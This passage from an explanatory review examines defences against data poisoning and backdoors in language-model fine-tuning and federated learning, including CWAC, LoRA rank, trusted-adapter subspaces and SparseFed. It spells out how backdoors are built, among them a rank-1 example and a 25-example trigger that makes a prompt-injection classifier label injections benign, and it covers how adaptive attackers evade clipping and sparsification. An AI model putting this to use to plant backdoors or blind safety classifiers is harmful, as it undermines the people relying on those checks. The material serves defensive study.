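where f′ is the slope of the layer's activation function. Freezing the layer makes ΔW zero but leaves the term W₀Δh. In the refusal example, W₀ was 3 and h fell by 0.8, which lowered the score by 2.4 without any change to the frozen weight.

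From this they conclude that no limit on weights alone is enough, but the algebra shows this only for a single layer. On a given prompt, a layer's input can change only if fine-tuning has changed weights in earlier layers, so a strict enough limit on the weights in every layer would also limit Δh. The argument does apply to SPPFT, because it leaves the layers before its frozen band free to change.

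Their method, CWAC, combines two limits. The weight limit removes the part of each update that would alter a layer's output on a set of harmful prompts, assuming the layer's inputs stay the same. It belongs to the family of subspace methods. For the activation limit, Peng and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activity as a long list of features with only a few active at once. They train it mostly on harmful prompts that the original model refused. During fine-tuning, CWAC keeps running the model on harmful prompts and adds a penalty when the safety-related features differ from their original values:

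total loss = task loss + λ × average squared change in the features

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is looser than freezing, because training can still change the features if the improvement on the customer's task is large enough.

On the three harmless tasks, CWAC's average harmful score ranged from 10% to 24%, depending on the model, compared with 20% to 37% for SPPFT. CWAC's task accuracy was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. When Peng and colleagues tested the two limits separately, each beat most of the rival defences, but the combination did best on all four models.

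But the comparison with SPPFT isn't quite even, because CWAC uses harmful prompts throughout fine-tuning, whereas SPPFT only freezes layers. Part of CWAC's advantage may come from using these prompts to keep the model's responses close to what they were before fine-tuning, which a provider could also do without restricting any weights.

### When the training data includes harmful examples

Unlike the other groups, Peng and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the training data, which is closer to what a malicious customer might upload. They used Llama-2-7B and the sentiment task, and the table shows the harmful score after training.

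| Share of harmful examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | SPPFT | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.85% | 32.51% | 9.85% |
| 5% | 72.70% | 40.90% | 10.50% |
| 10% | 78.92% | 45.80% | 20.03% |
| 20% | 74.90% | 57.60% | 22.57% |
| 50% | 82.02% | 64.90% | 30.78% |

SPPFT still helped at every level, but its harmful score doubled between the harmless data and the half-harmful data, where nearly two-thirds of the model's answers to harmful prompts were unsafe. CWAC's score tripled but remained much lower. Task accuracy stayed above 88% for both methods throughout, so a customer who checked only the sentiment task would have seen little sign of a problem.

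The harmful examples came from public collections of openly harmful prompts. A provider could probably filter out many of them before training, so this test is most relevant to examples that a filter misses. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly measured refusals of explicitly harmful requests, on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and that subtler safety failures need more study.

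CWAC was also sensitive to the learning rate. When Peng and colleagues raised it, the harmful score rose from 35% to 68% with CWAC and from 53% to 80% with ordinary fine-tuning. A provider offering this kind of protection would therefore have to control the learning rate as well as the list of frozen weights, even if a customer's task would benefit from a higher one.

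## Does low-rank or subspace fine-tuning resist poisoning?

Many developers already limit how fine-tuning can change a language model, because they use LoRA to save memory. If LoRA also protected against poisoned data, these developers would already have a defence. In published tests, models fine-tuned with LoRA were somewhat harder to backdoor than fully fine-tuned ones, but the attacks often still worked. A newer method, which lets training change the weights only in directions taken from trusted adapters, did better in one early study.

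### How much can a low-rank update change?

LoRA keeps each original matrix W fixed and adds BA, the product of two thin matrices that it trains. In the earlier example of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8, this leaves 256 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning. The saving can be much larger across a whole model. *LoRA* (2021) reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters on GPT-3.

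A backdoor may need very few of those numbers. Suppose a layer has three inputs, and the third is 1 when the attacker's trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The layer produces a "harmful" score and a "harmless" score, and the higher score determines the label. An attacker could use an update of rank 1, the lowest possible, with A = (0, 0, 1) and B = (−5, 5), written as a column. BA then subtracts 5 from the "harmful" score and adds 5 to the "harmless" score when the trigger is present, and otherwise changes neither score.

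In general, A measures r features of the input and B determines how the output responds to them. A backdoor needs only one feature that detects the trigger, so a rank-8 update has seven left for the intended task. Real triggers usually overlap with ordinary inputs, so a real backdoor would also disturb some of those inputs. Still, low rank doesn't rule out backdoors, and it could only help by making them harder to find during training.

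### What the kernel analysis predicts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, studied this with the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel multiplies the gradients of the model's output entry by entry and adds up the results:

K(x, x′) = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x′)

The kernel measures how much a training step on x changes the output on x′. In the four-parameter model from earlier, the output's gradient is the three inputs followed by a 1, so the kernel for the inputs (2, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 1) is 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7. The original training step had an error of 2 and a learning rate of 0.05, so it should lower the prediction for (1, 1, 1) by 0.05 × 2 × 7 = 0.7. The prediction does fall from 3 to 2.3.

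For a layer whose input is h, full fine-tuning adds h · h′ to the kernel. LoRA adds (Ah) · (Ah′), because its updates can respond only to the features that A measures. In standard LoRA software, B starts at zero and A starts with small random entries of variance 1/(3n), where n is the number of inputs. With 4,096 inputs and rank 8, AᵀA then has eight eigenvalues near 1/3, and the other 4,088 are zero. So at the same learning rate, the layer at first learns about a third as fast as in full fine-tuning in eight directions, and not at all in the rest. (Liang and colleagues state these eigenvalues for AᵀA − I, where each should be lower by 1, but LoRA's kernel is still the smaller one.)

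They then prove that, under the usual settings, two measures of how richly training can change the model's outputs are never larger for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. They take this to mean that LoRA is generally harder to poison, but argue informally that the type of attack matters. A backdoor has to make the model treat triggered inputs differently from ordinary ones, whereas an untargeted attack, such as randomly changing labels, does the most damage when each bad example also affects ordinary inputs.

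Compressing the inputs into fewer dimensions makes them harder to tell apart. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative, while in eight dimensions it is about 0.35. A backdoor that changes how the model responds to the trigger will therefore also affect more ordinary text, and training on correctly labelled examples will work against it. For the same reason, a wrongly labelled example will do more damage to ordinary predictions.

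The experiments are better evidence than the proof because the theory has two weaknesses. First, it treats the kernel as constant during training, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks. In practice, A also changes and can turn towards the trigger, as in the rank-1 example. Second, the theory counts a large kernel value between a clean example and its poisoned version as a sign of vulnerability, but the value can be large because the two gradients agree, in which case the poison would hardly change training.

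### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Liang and colleagues mainly tested BERT-large, an older language model, on six tasks with two possible labels each, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They used rank 8 and repeated each run five times.

The untargeted attack randomly flipped the labels of between 5% and 35% of the training examples. LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning. The gap was small on film reviews but clearer on two tasks about questions, and it grew as more labels were flipped.

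The backdoor attack added the trigger "[.*?]" to between 0.1% and 0.45% of the training examples and set their labels to 1. High accuracy on test examples containing the trigger means the backdoor mostly failed. On this measure, LoRA scored up to 30% higher than full fine-tuning on some tasks and about the same on one. Both kinds of model behaved normally on examples without the trigger.

They also tried four other backdoors, for which they report accuracy and recall rather than attack accuracy. The attack accuracies below follow from those figures if the attacker's label was always 1, as in the main test.

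| Backdoor | Attack accuracy, full fine-tuning | Attack accuracy, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Several triggers | 33% | 19% |
| Writing style as the trigger | 49% | 27% |
| Trigger added without changing labels | 12% | 11% |
| Altered task instructions | 99% | 96% |

LoRA nearly halved attack accuracy in the first two rows. The third attack mostly failed even without LoRA, since a clean model already mislabels about 8% of these examples as 1. The fourth worked almost perfectly against both methods.

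The advantage was also small on a newer model. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the Alpaca instructions and poisoned 2% of the data so that a trigger would make the model comply with requests it should refuse.

| Backdoor | Attack success, full fine-tuning | Attack success, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90.9% | 84.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| VPI | 86.9% | 84.8% |

These percentages are consistent with a test of 99 prompts. If so, LoRA stopped only six, four and two more attacks than full fine-tuning, and differences that small could be due to chance. Some of the successful attacks may also not have depended on the trigger, because Wei and colleagues found in their freezing experiment that training on clean Alpaca data can by itself destroy a model's refusals.

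When Liang and colleagues varied the rank from 4 to 512, higher ranks made the model more resistant to flipped labels but more vulnerable to backdoors. With 30% of the film-review labels flipped, accuracy fell sharply once the rank was below about 16. To protect against backdoors, they recommend the lowest rank at which the model still performs the task well.

However, they used a learning rate ten times higher for low ranks than for high ones, so rank may not explain the whole difference. *Poison with Style* (2026) provides some independent evidence that rank matters. In its tests, a backdoor that made a code-writing model produce insecure code succeeded more often as the rank rose from 4 to 32.

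Starting A with smaller random entries also made backdoors less effective, as the theory predicts. It made little difference to the damage from flipped labels, although the theory predicts an increase. Liang and colleagues suggest that the second result differs from the prediction because A changes during training, so its starting values don't fully determine the kernel.

### A backdoor from 25 examples

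Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested the assumption that an adapter is too small and constrained to be much use to attackers. He trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, on 546 examples to classify prompts as benign or as prompt injections (text that tries to hijack an AI system's instructions).

To poison the training data, Lelle copied some of the injections, put the trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each copy, and labelled the copies benign. He added them to the clean examples and trained a rank-16 adapter. Attack accuracy is the share of 60 test injections beginning with the trigger that the model classified as benign.

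| Poisoned examples | Attack accuracy | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 2% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 31% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 73% | 96.3% |
| 25 | 100% | 95.7% |

The rows for 15 and 20 poisoned examples are averages of three runs. With 25 poisoned examples, which made up 4.4% of the enlarged training set (Lelle gives 4.2%), the backdoor worked every time. Accuracy without the trigger matched the clean adapter's, so testing only on ordinary prompts would not have revealed the backdoor.

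The attack also worked on other models, but the number of examples it needed varied. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, five poisoned examples gave an attack accuracy of 58%, and 15 were enough for it to work almost every time. On Llama 3.2 1B, 25 examples gave about 97%, 90% and 30% in three runs. A different trigger phrase, tested on the original model, averaged 79% with 25 examples.

Lelle also tested lower and higher ranks. With 25 poisoned examples, attack accuracy averaged 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy without the trigger stayed between 95% and 97%, so the lower rank weakened the backdoor without harming the classifier's ordinary work. But an attacker could probably raise the 53% by adding more poisoned examples.

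These results are compatible with Liang and colleagues' findings, because LoRA can resist poisoning better than full fine-tuning and still be a poor defence. Liang and colleagues compared the two methods, but Lelle's main contributions don't include that comparison, so his results can't show which is safer. He also poisoned about ten times as large a share of the data as they did in their main test. Liang and colleagues' own results show that LoRA can be easy to backdoor, with attack accuracy of 96% for altered instructions and at least 85% on Llama-3.2-3B.

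Lelle's tests all used the same small, two-label task, which is probably easier to backdoor than a chatbot's full range of behaviour. But the problem extends beyond classifiers. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) used five kinds of backdoored adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, and all five shifted the model's internal representation of refusal more than an adapter trained on a clean task did.

In Lelle's scenario, the attacker publishes a finished adapter and therefore chooses its rank, so a defender can't use a low rank as protection. However, he produced the backdoor by changing only the training data, which a malicious customer of a fine-tuning service could also do. The provider of such a service could set the rank to 8.

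Even then, the adapter would have a large capacity relative to its training data. Lelle applied LoRA to seven matrices in every layer. Judging by the model's dimensions, that would give about 9 million trainable parameters at rank 8, for a training set of fewer than 600 examples.

### Training only in directions from trusted adapters

Polly (2026), in *Learning Only What Valid Adapters Can Express*, tried a much tighter restriction, with only 128 trainable numbers for the whole model. These numbers set how far the model moves along directions taken from 196 public LoRA adapters for flan-t5-large, a language model already trained to follow instructions on many tasks. The defence uses past honest training to decide which changes to allow, which makes it a version of the permitting policy behind SparseFed.

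The allowed updates lie in what mathematicians call the affine span of the adapters. To construct it, write each adapter as a long list of numbers and take the average, m. Then find directions d₁, d₂ and so on that describe how the adapters differ from one another. Training can produce only updates of the form

m + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₁₂₈d₁₂₈

and it adjusts only the 128 values of z.

With just two adapters, (1, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 0), the affine span is the straight line through both. Every allowed update has the form (1 + 2z, 0, 2 − 2z), so training can never change the second number, and the other two always add up to 3. But z can be any number, so training could still reach (101, 0, −98), far from both adapters. Polly says the real method has the same limitation, and that it gives empirical protection against the attacks he tested rather than proof that no harmful behaviour is reachable.

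The 196 adapters span at most 195 dimensions, and Polly used 128 coordinates within that space. He argues that such a small space can be enough because different adapters make similar changes. On the tasks he evaluated, between 30% and 38% of the length of an adapter's update was redundant.

The main poisoning test was targeted label inversion, in which the training data teaches the model wrong answers.

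| | Ordinary LoRA | 128 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Clean classification data | Baseline | About the same accuracy |
| Inverted labels, tasks the pool covers | 3–26% | 62–96% |

The percentages are the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one. The difference is large, but part of it may come from what the model could do before the test. Flan-t5-large had already been trained on many tasks, and a model that learned nothing from the new data wouldn't learn the wrong answers either. The comparison on clean data is therefore essential, especially on tasks where the original model did poorly.

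It's unclear why the restricted model couldn't learn the inverted labels. If the allowed directions include one that helps the model answer correctly, training could also move the weights in the opposite direction. In the earlier rank-1 example, reversing the signs in B would reverse the backdoor. But in a network with many layers, reversing an adapter may damage the skill it taught instead of producing consistently wrong answers.

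Under the restriction, the training loss was also about 120 times higher on corrupted data than on clean data, because the model couldn't fit the bad examples. A provider could treat this as a warning sign and stop training when the loss stays that high. This would probably also stop some honest customers' training, because an unusual task may need directions that the pool doesn't contain. Polly says that ordinary fine-tuning performs better on tasks the pool covers poorly.

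Any protection depends on the pool of adapters being trustworthy. If one of the 196 adapters contains a backdoor, the affine span includes that adapter, and reducing the span to 128 coordinates may not remove it. If it remains, training could move the model towards the backdoor by changing only those coordinates.

Public adapters are a risky source for the pool. Lelle notes that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, which users often download without checking them properly. *LoRATK* describes an attack in which someone trains one backdoored adapter and merges it with many useful ones without further training. The merged adapters keep both the backdoor and their useful abilities, so good performance on a task is little evidence that an adapter is safe to include. A provider could train the whole pool itself on data it has checked, but it would need many clean datasets before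 it could protect any customers.

### Free parameters or reachable behaviours?

The number of trainable parameters matters to some extent. Lelle's rank-8 adapters were harder to backdoor than his rank-16 adapters on the same data, and *Poison with Style* reports a similar pattern on a different kind of model. But limiting rank is a crude defence, because a useful adapter needs to represent several features of its inputs, while a backdoor may need only one.

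The size of an adapter's weight update is also a poor guide to how quickly it will relearn a backdoor. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) retrained a backdoored adapter on poisoned data after altering it in different ways. When random noise was added to make the update longer, the backdoor worked every time after one pass through the data. When the columns of B were shuffled or rotated, which kept the update's length the same but destroyed its link to the trigger, the backdoor never worked after the first pass but worked every time after the second. The shuffled adapter's loss after the first pass was almost the same as when training from scratch. The directions in the old adapter therefore made the backdoor faster to relearn, but the model could learn it without them.

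Results with flipped and inverted labels also suggest that the number of trainable parameters matters less than the choice of directions. Liang and colleagues found that lower ranks made random label flips more harmful. If having few trainable parameters were the main cause, Polly's 128 coordinates should have done worse than LoRA on wrong labels, but they did far better. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed, and inverting labels is more systematic than flipping them at random.

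The most direct evidence comes from two backdoor tests by Polly in which the attacker knew the allowed directions and optimised within them. The attack succeeded 8% of the time on the task where the target behaviour was unlike anything in the pool, compared with 100% for ordinary LoRA. It succeeded 85% of the time on the other task, where the target matched a common behaviour in the pool. Both tests used 128 free parameters, so the parameter count can't explain the difference. Polly cautions that two tasks only suggest this pattern.

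If the pattern holds, the restriction would be weakest against attackers who want an ordinary output for the wrong input. Lelle's backdoor, for example, made the classifier answer "benign", which was also the correct answer for every harmless prompt.

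## What does the restriction cost in accuracy?

A restriction that blocks an attacker's changes can also block changes needed for honest training. In CIFAR-10 tests without attackers, SparseFed's accuracy was 3 points below an undefended model's when the server changed 50,000 parameters per round, and 10 points below when it changed 1,000. Restricted fine-tuning of language models has often reduced accuracy less, at least when the new task was close to what the model could already do. These losses are averages, and they can be much larger for unusual users.

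### Why the cost can be small

If a few entries hold most of an update, applying only those entries gives most of the benefit of the full step. Error feedback lets the server apply the other entries once they have built up.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) tested a similar delay in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. In one of their methods, several computers train copies of the same language model and periodically exchange their changes. Each computer sends only the changes large enough to alter the rounded weights the model calculates with, and stores the rest for the next exchange. On maths problems, four models trained this way did as well as models whose computers exchanged everything. In the largest test, the method cut traffic more than 17-fold.

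The delay barely reduced accuracy here, but each delayed change was too small to affect the model's next calculation. SparseFed is much more restrictive because it also delays changes that would have had an immediate effect.

### SparseFed's convergence theorem

Panda and colleagues argue that without attackers, SparseFed eventually converges at the same rate as ordinary training. With two corrections explained below, their theorem is:

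min E‖∇L(θₜ)‖² ≤ [4(L(θ₀) − L*) + ℓσ²] / (2√(T+1)) + 4ℓ²σ²(1 − δ) / (δ²(T+1))

Here L is the loss, L* is its lowest possible value, T is the number of rounds and E is an average over the randomness in training. The left side is the smallest squared gradient length across all rounds. A value near zero means that small steps would barely reduce the loss, but the model may still be inaccurate.

The theorem assumes that:

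- moving the model a distance x changes the gradient by at most ℓx
- the updates equal the true gradient on average, and their average squared length is at most σ²
- each device makes only one pass through its data per round
- selection keeps at least a share δ of the squared length of the vector it selects from.

The printed version omits the square on the left side and subtracts parameters where it should subtract losses. It also gives a learning rate that shrinks every round, but the earlier theorem it relies on uses a constant rate, which must be 1/√(T+1) here.

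Only the last term depends on selection. It shrinks faster than the first term as T grows, so selection eventually stops mattering, but this could take a very long time. Top-k selection is only guaranteed to keep a share k/d of the squared length, which is 0.015% for the CIFAR-10 network with k = 1,000. With that share and ℓ = 1, the last term is about 72,000σ² after 2,400 rounds. A bound this large adds nothing to the second assumption, which already limits the squared gradient to σ².

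The result is much better if large entries dominate. In the earlier example with ten entries of 10 and 990 entries of 0.1, the top ten account for 99% of the squared length, and the last term would be below 0.0001σ². Selection discarded almost half of the ℓ1 norm there, so it can weaken SparseFed's security bound a lot while hardly slowing honest training.

Panda and colleagues don't report δ for a real network. It has to hold for the stored changes as well as the new ones, and the store fills up with small entries that are repeatedly left out of the top k, which can lower δ. Data that varies between devices can also lower it. Suppose each of 100 devices needs to change a different set of 1,000 parameters, with no overlap and all by equal amounts. Setting k = 1,000 would lose nothing from any single device's update, but the average update is spread over 100,000 parameters, and its top 1,000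 hold only 1% of its squared length.

The theorem also leaves out momentum and clipping. Clipping can break the assumption that updates are right on average. If nine devices send 1 for some parameter and the tenth sends −9, the average is 0 and the parameter should not change. With a clipping limit of 1, the −9 becomes −1, the average becomes 0.8, and the server moves the parameter in the direction of the other nine updates.

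### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 without attackers

Panda and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy with 10,000 honest devices and averaged three runs for each setting. The third column is calculated from the length of the run (2,400 rounds) and the size of the network.

| Defence | Parameters changed per round | Average changes per parameter | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2,400 | 90.0% |
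| Clipping alone | 100% | 2,400 | 88.0% |
| SparseFed, k = 50,000 | 0.76% | 18 | 87.0% |
| SparseFed, k = 5,000 | 0.076% | 1.8 | 83.2% |
| SparseFed, k = 1,000 | 0.015% | 0.37 | 79.8% |

With k = 1,000, the server can make at most 2.4 million changes over the whole run, but the network has 6.6 million parameters, so at least 63% of them never change. Error feedback therefore can't apply all the updates it has stored. An accuracy of almost 80% is impressive for a network in which most parameters keep their random starting values, but the model makes twice as many errors as the undefended one.

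In their introduction, Panda and colleagues claim that SparseFed reduces test accuracy by at most 1%. In these results, that is true only when k is 50,000 and SparseFed is compared with clipping alone. Compared with no defence, the loss is 3 points at that setting and larger at the other two. At k = 1,000, SparseFed was also no more accurate than trimmed mean (80.8%) or Bulyan (80.4%), when both were configured for two attackers per round. The paper has no similar comparison for CIFAR-100 or FEMNIST, which are harder tasks.

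Increasing k doesn't always help. When the server changed all 6.6 million parameters each round, which clears all the momentum, accuracy was only 44%.

### Which k gave the protection?

A defender needs high test accuracy and low attack accuracy from the same value of k. Panda and colleagues give k = 1,000 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST in the main text, but in the appendix they say they used 5,000 for most experiments on those datasets. The 4.6% attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore probably corresponds to a clean test accuracy of about 80%, or perhaps 83%, but not 87%.

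This may also help explain why the appendix has a second, higher attack accuracy of 25.6%. The model in that test lost 6.6 points of test accuracy, close to the 6.8 points lost with k = 5,000 and no attackers. If the 4.6% came from k = 1,000, the difference in k could explain part of the gap, along with the learning-rate loophole.

There is some evidence that k = 50,000 also works, because the successful FetchSGD comparison used that setting. But that test closed the learning-rate loophole, and the main table of attack accuracies does not include k = 50,000. The setting with the best evidence of protection is therefore not the one that loses the least accuracy.

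Panda and colleagues also provide a procedure for choosing k:

1. Start with k = d/r, where d is the number of parameters and r is the number of rounds in one pass through the data.
2. Compute several gradients on sample data, keep the k largest entries of each, and average the ℓ1 norm of what is left out.
3. If that loss is above a chosen limit, add d/r to k and repeat.

For CIFAR-10, r is 100, so the procedure starts at about 65,700 and can only go up, which means it can't have produced 1,000, 5,000 or 50,000. For FEMNIST, the network has 40 million parameters and one pass takes 1,000 rounds, so the starting value is 40,000. That matches the k in the main text, although the appendix gives 400,000, apparently for the same network.

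The procedure also measures fresh gradients and ignores stored changes. Panda and colleagues expect engineers could tune k on a single device, but in the 100-device example above, this would have made k far too small.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already works, so it may need to change less than training from scratch. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, tuning the learning rate for each. On small and medium-sized sets of example answers, LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

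Thinking Machines explain the second result by counting information. A right-or-wrong reward gives about one bit per attempt, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, which should be more than enough to store them.

LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when the dataset was too large for the adapter's capacity, and sometimes when each training step used many examples. Adapters on the attention matrices alone also did worse than adapters on the MLP layers (the layers that process each word's data separately), although the two had about the same number of parameters (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion).

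Other studies more often found a loss of accuracy. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a comparison on more than 100 tasks with T5-base, an older language model, in which LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning. On Llama-2-7B, LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 also did worse than full fine-tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap when the model was trained to follow instructions, but not in continued pretraining, which usually means training on large amounts of new text. LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate, so poorly chosen learning rates may explain some of these gaps. But some studies that found no gap used the same data to pick the best version of a model and to report its score.

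A restriction can improve accuracy, perhaps because it stops the model from fitting accidental details of a small dataset. In *Beyond LoRA* (2026), full fine-tuning gave an image model the lowest test accuracy on CIFAR-10 of the methods compared. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) describes a method that chooses a few layers before training and applies LoRA only to those. With adapters on 8 of its 28 layers, a small Qwen model scored 59.1% on commonsense questions, compared with 56.9% when every layer had one. On three larger models, the method's average gain was between 1.2 and 1.6 points. These gains are over ordinary LoRA, not full fine-tuning.

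Two models with the same accuracy can still differ in other ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce weight matrices with very different structures. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, they also showed that LoRA can add new directions to the weights that cause forgetting. But *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA changes a model's word predictions less than full fine-tuning does. A provider would have to test the model's older abilities as well as its performance on the new task.

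### Masks chosen before training

LoRA limits the directions in which weights can change, so it is only indirect evidence about masks that freeze individual parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning changes only a minority of parameters, tested such masks directly. They repeated two finished training runs with everything frozen except the parameters that had changed the first time. In one run, the restricted model scored 72.2% on maths problems and the unrestricted model 69.8%. In the other, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, the restricted model averaged 41.9% and the unrestricted model 40.3%. Over 90% of the weights ended up the same as in the unrestricted models.

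Mukherjee and colleagues had to finish the full run to find the mask, so their result doesn't show that a mask chosen in advance would preserve accuracy. If an attacker had poisoned the data, the mask would probably also have included the parameters that the attack needed.

A mask from an earlier, trusted run would avoid that problem but would miss more of the parameters the new run would change. When Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the random seed between two runs, each run's mask covered about 60% of the parameters the other run changed, compared with 37% for a random mask of the same size. When they changed the data instead, one mask covered only 27% of the parameters the other run changed, partly because that mask was smaller.

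Training may also have been pushing on parameters that look unchanged. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of parameters receive a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, but most updates are too small to change a parameter's value once it is rounded to 16 bits. A weight of 0.5 has to move by about 0.002 before its rounded value changes. At a typical update size of 0.000003, that takes about 650 updates in the same direction.

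*Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that longer training tends to change more parameters. In one model in *The Path Not Taken* (2025), reinforcement learning left only 36.3% of the parameters unchanged. A mask based on a short run could let too few parameters change in a long one.

Zhang and colleagues provide the closest test of a mask chosen in advance. They selected parameters by Fisher information, which they estimated from 800 training prompts and the model's own answers, without using rewards. Training only 5% of the parameters gave 98.8% of the improvement from full training, compared with about 85% for the 0.1% mask mentioned earlier. Random masks of the same sizes did substantially worse. After 1,000 steps of full training, 73% of the parameters initially in the top 0.1% were still there, so the original choice stayed fairly relevant.

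These tests used one small model and maths problems, so the cost could be higher elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues' own theory suggests when. They prove that the expected gradient for parameter i satisfies

|gᵢ| ≤ s · √Fᵢ

where Fᵢ is the parameter's Fisher information and s is the strength of the training signal. With right-or-wrong rewards, s is at most 0.5. With example answers, s depends on how unlikely the model finds them. Suppose a model gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, but the training examples contain each answer equally often. Then s is about 4.9, so the limit on the gradient outside the mask is about ten times higher.

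Measurements by Mukherjee and colleagues fit this pattern. Supervised fine-tuning on answers close to the model's own left 91% of parameters unchanged, while fine-tuning on less familiar answers left about 7% unchanged. A mask that barely reduces accuracy when a model practises maths might therefore reduce it much more when the model has to learn a new language. Freezing the wrong parameters can also reduce accuracy substantially on an ordinary task, as SPPFT's losses on maths problems showed.

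### Rare classes and unusual users

Suppose 1% of the test images belong to a rare class, and a restriction lowers accuracy only on that class, from 80% to zero. Average accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points, so the loss would still be within a promised limit of one percentage point.

The 10-point loss in average accuracy at k = 1,000 could mean a loss of about 10 points on every class, or almost total failure on one of CIFAR-10's ten equally sized classes and little change on the others. Panda and colleagues don't report accuracy by class or by device, so their results don't show which happened.

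The restriction probably reduces accuracy more on some devices than on others. If 2% of devices need a change that no others need, they contribute as little to the average as 2% of devices controlled by an attacker, and top-k selection delays both groups' changes equally. Clipping can make this worse, as in the example with ten devices, because devices on which the model performs badly tend to send the longest updates.

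Choosing a mask in advance can also leave these users out. If 1% of the prompts used to estimate Fisher information are in a rare language, a parameter that scores 1 on those prompts and 0 on all others averages 0.01. It ranks below a parameter that scores 0.02 on every prompt, even though it matters 50 times more for the rare language. Error feedback can't help here, because the first parameter stays frozen for the whole run.

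*FUSE* (2026) measures a related problem in defences that reject whole updates. It studies a kind of federated learning that gives extra weight to devices on which the model does badly. H-nobs, a defence that filters updates by length, rejected 22.2% to 35.7% of the honest updates with the highest losses, and 91.7% under the worst attack, while catching only 61.1% to 68.6% of the malicious ones. The paper's new method rejected at most 9.7% of the same honest group and typically caught 85.7% to 99.8% of malicious updates, although it failed to pick out the mildest attack in a test on news articles. If other groups can reproduce this, protecting a federated model may not require excluding so many of the users for whom it works badly.

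*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes similar research in which defences mistook honest users with rare data for attackers, which especially affected minority groups. Neither source measures the effect of sparse updates. Top-k selection might do less harm than these filters because it delays unusual changes rather than rejecting the whole update. A defender could test this by repeating the CIFAR-10 comparison without attackers and reporting accuracy for each class and for the worst-performing devices.

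## What can an attacker who knows the restriction do?

Top-k selection delays changes that few devices submit, and attackers who know this can design their attacks to get around it. In one test by Panda and colleagues, knowing exactly which parameters SparseFed was about to change barely helped the attackers. SparseFed also weakened but didn't stop Neurotoxin, a different attack that avoids the parameters honest devices change most.

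### Why the attacker should know the defence

A defence can pass a test only because the attack was poorly suited to it, so researchers also test against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design their attack around it. It is reasonable to assume attackers have this knowledge in federated learning, because part of the training program runs on the participants' own devices. SparseFed's code is also public, so an attacker could practise on their own copy.

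Knowing the defence helped attackers a lot in some of the earlier tests. Lockdown failed when attackers refused to update their masks. Norm clipping failed when attackers colluded and kept their updates within the limit, although that test also had twice as many attackers.

Attackers also need to tune their attack. In a FEMNIST test, Panda and colleagues varied how many examples the attackers processed at a time. At the worst setting, the attack flipped about a hundredth as many labels as at the best one, because the attackers made too little progress in each round and honest devices soon undid it. Anyone who tested only that setting would have thought the model was safe.

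### What the attacker might know

| Knowledge | Who could have it | Attack that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule and its settings | Probably any determined attacker | FixMask, against Lockdown |
| Which parameters changed in earlier rounds | Participants who compare successive models | Neurotoxin |
| Which parameters will survive the final vote | Someone with access to the other masks or the result | Omniscience, against Lockdown |
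| Every honest update in the current round | Someone who can spy on the other devices or the server | The attackers assumed in the LASA tests |
| Which parameters the server is about to change | Someone who also knows what the server has stored | The known-parameter attack on SparseFed |

*Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (LASA) assumes that attackers know every honest update in each round. Few real attackers could get this information from thousands of phones. The assumption is still useful because a defence that withstands such attackers doesn't depend on keeping the updates secret.

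Panda and colleagues call it unrealistic for an attacker to know which parameters SparseFed is about to change, which seems right for the current round. But attackers can easily see which parameters changed in the previous round, because the server sends those sparse changes to the devices.

### The test with known parameters

Panda and colleagues tested attackers who knew which k parameters the server would change in the current round. The attackers trained on their poisoned examples, discarded any changes to other parameters, and kept their updates within the clipping limit. This improved only negligibly on the ordinary attack. The researchers conclude that clipping and the small number of changeable parameters together form a "fundamental barrier" for the attacker.

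One attack design can't establish that, and they don't say which dataset or value of k they used. The earlier example with ten devices and five parameters also shows why we might expect this design to do badly. If the attacker knows that the server will change the first two parameters, it can use its whole update to push the second one down, which lowers the average there from 0.45 to 0.35. The server applies this at once, but the attacker has still contributed only 0.1, as it did to the fifth parameter before.

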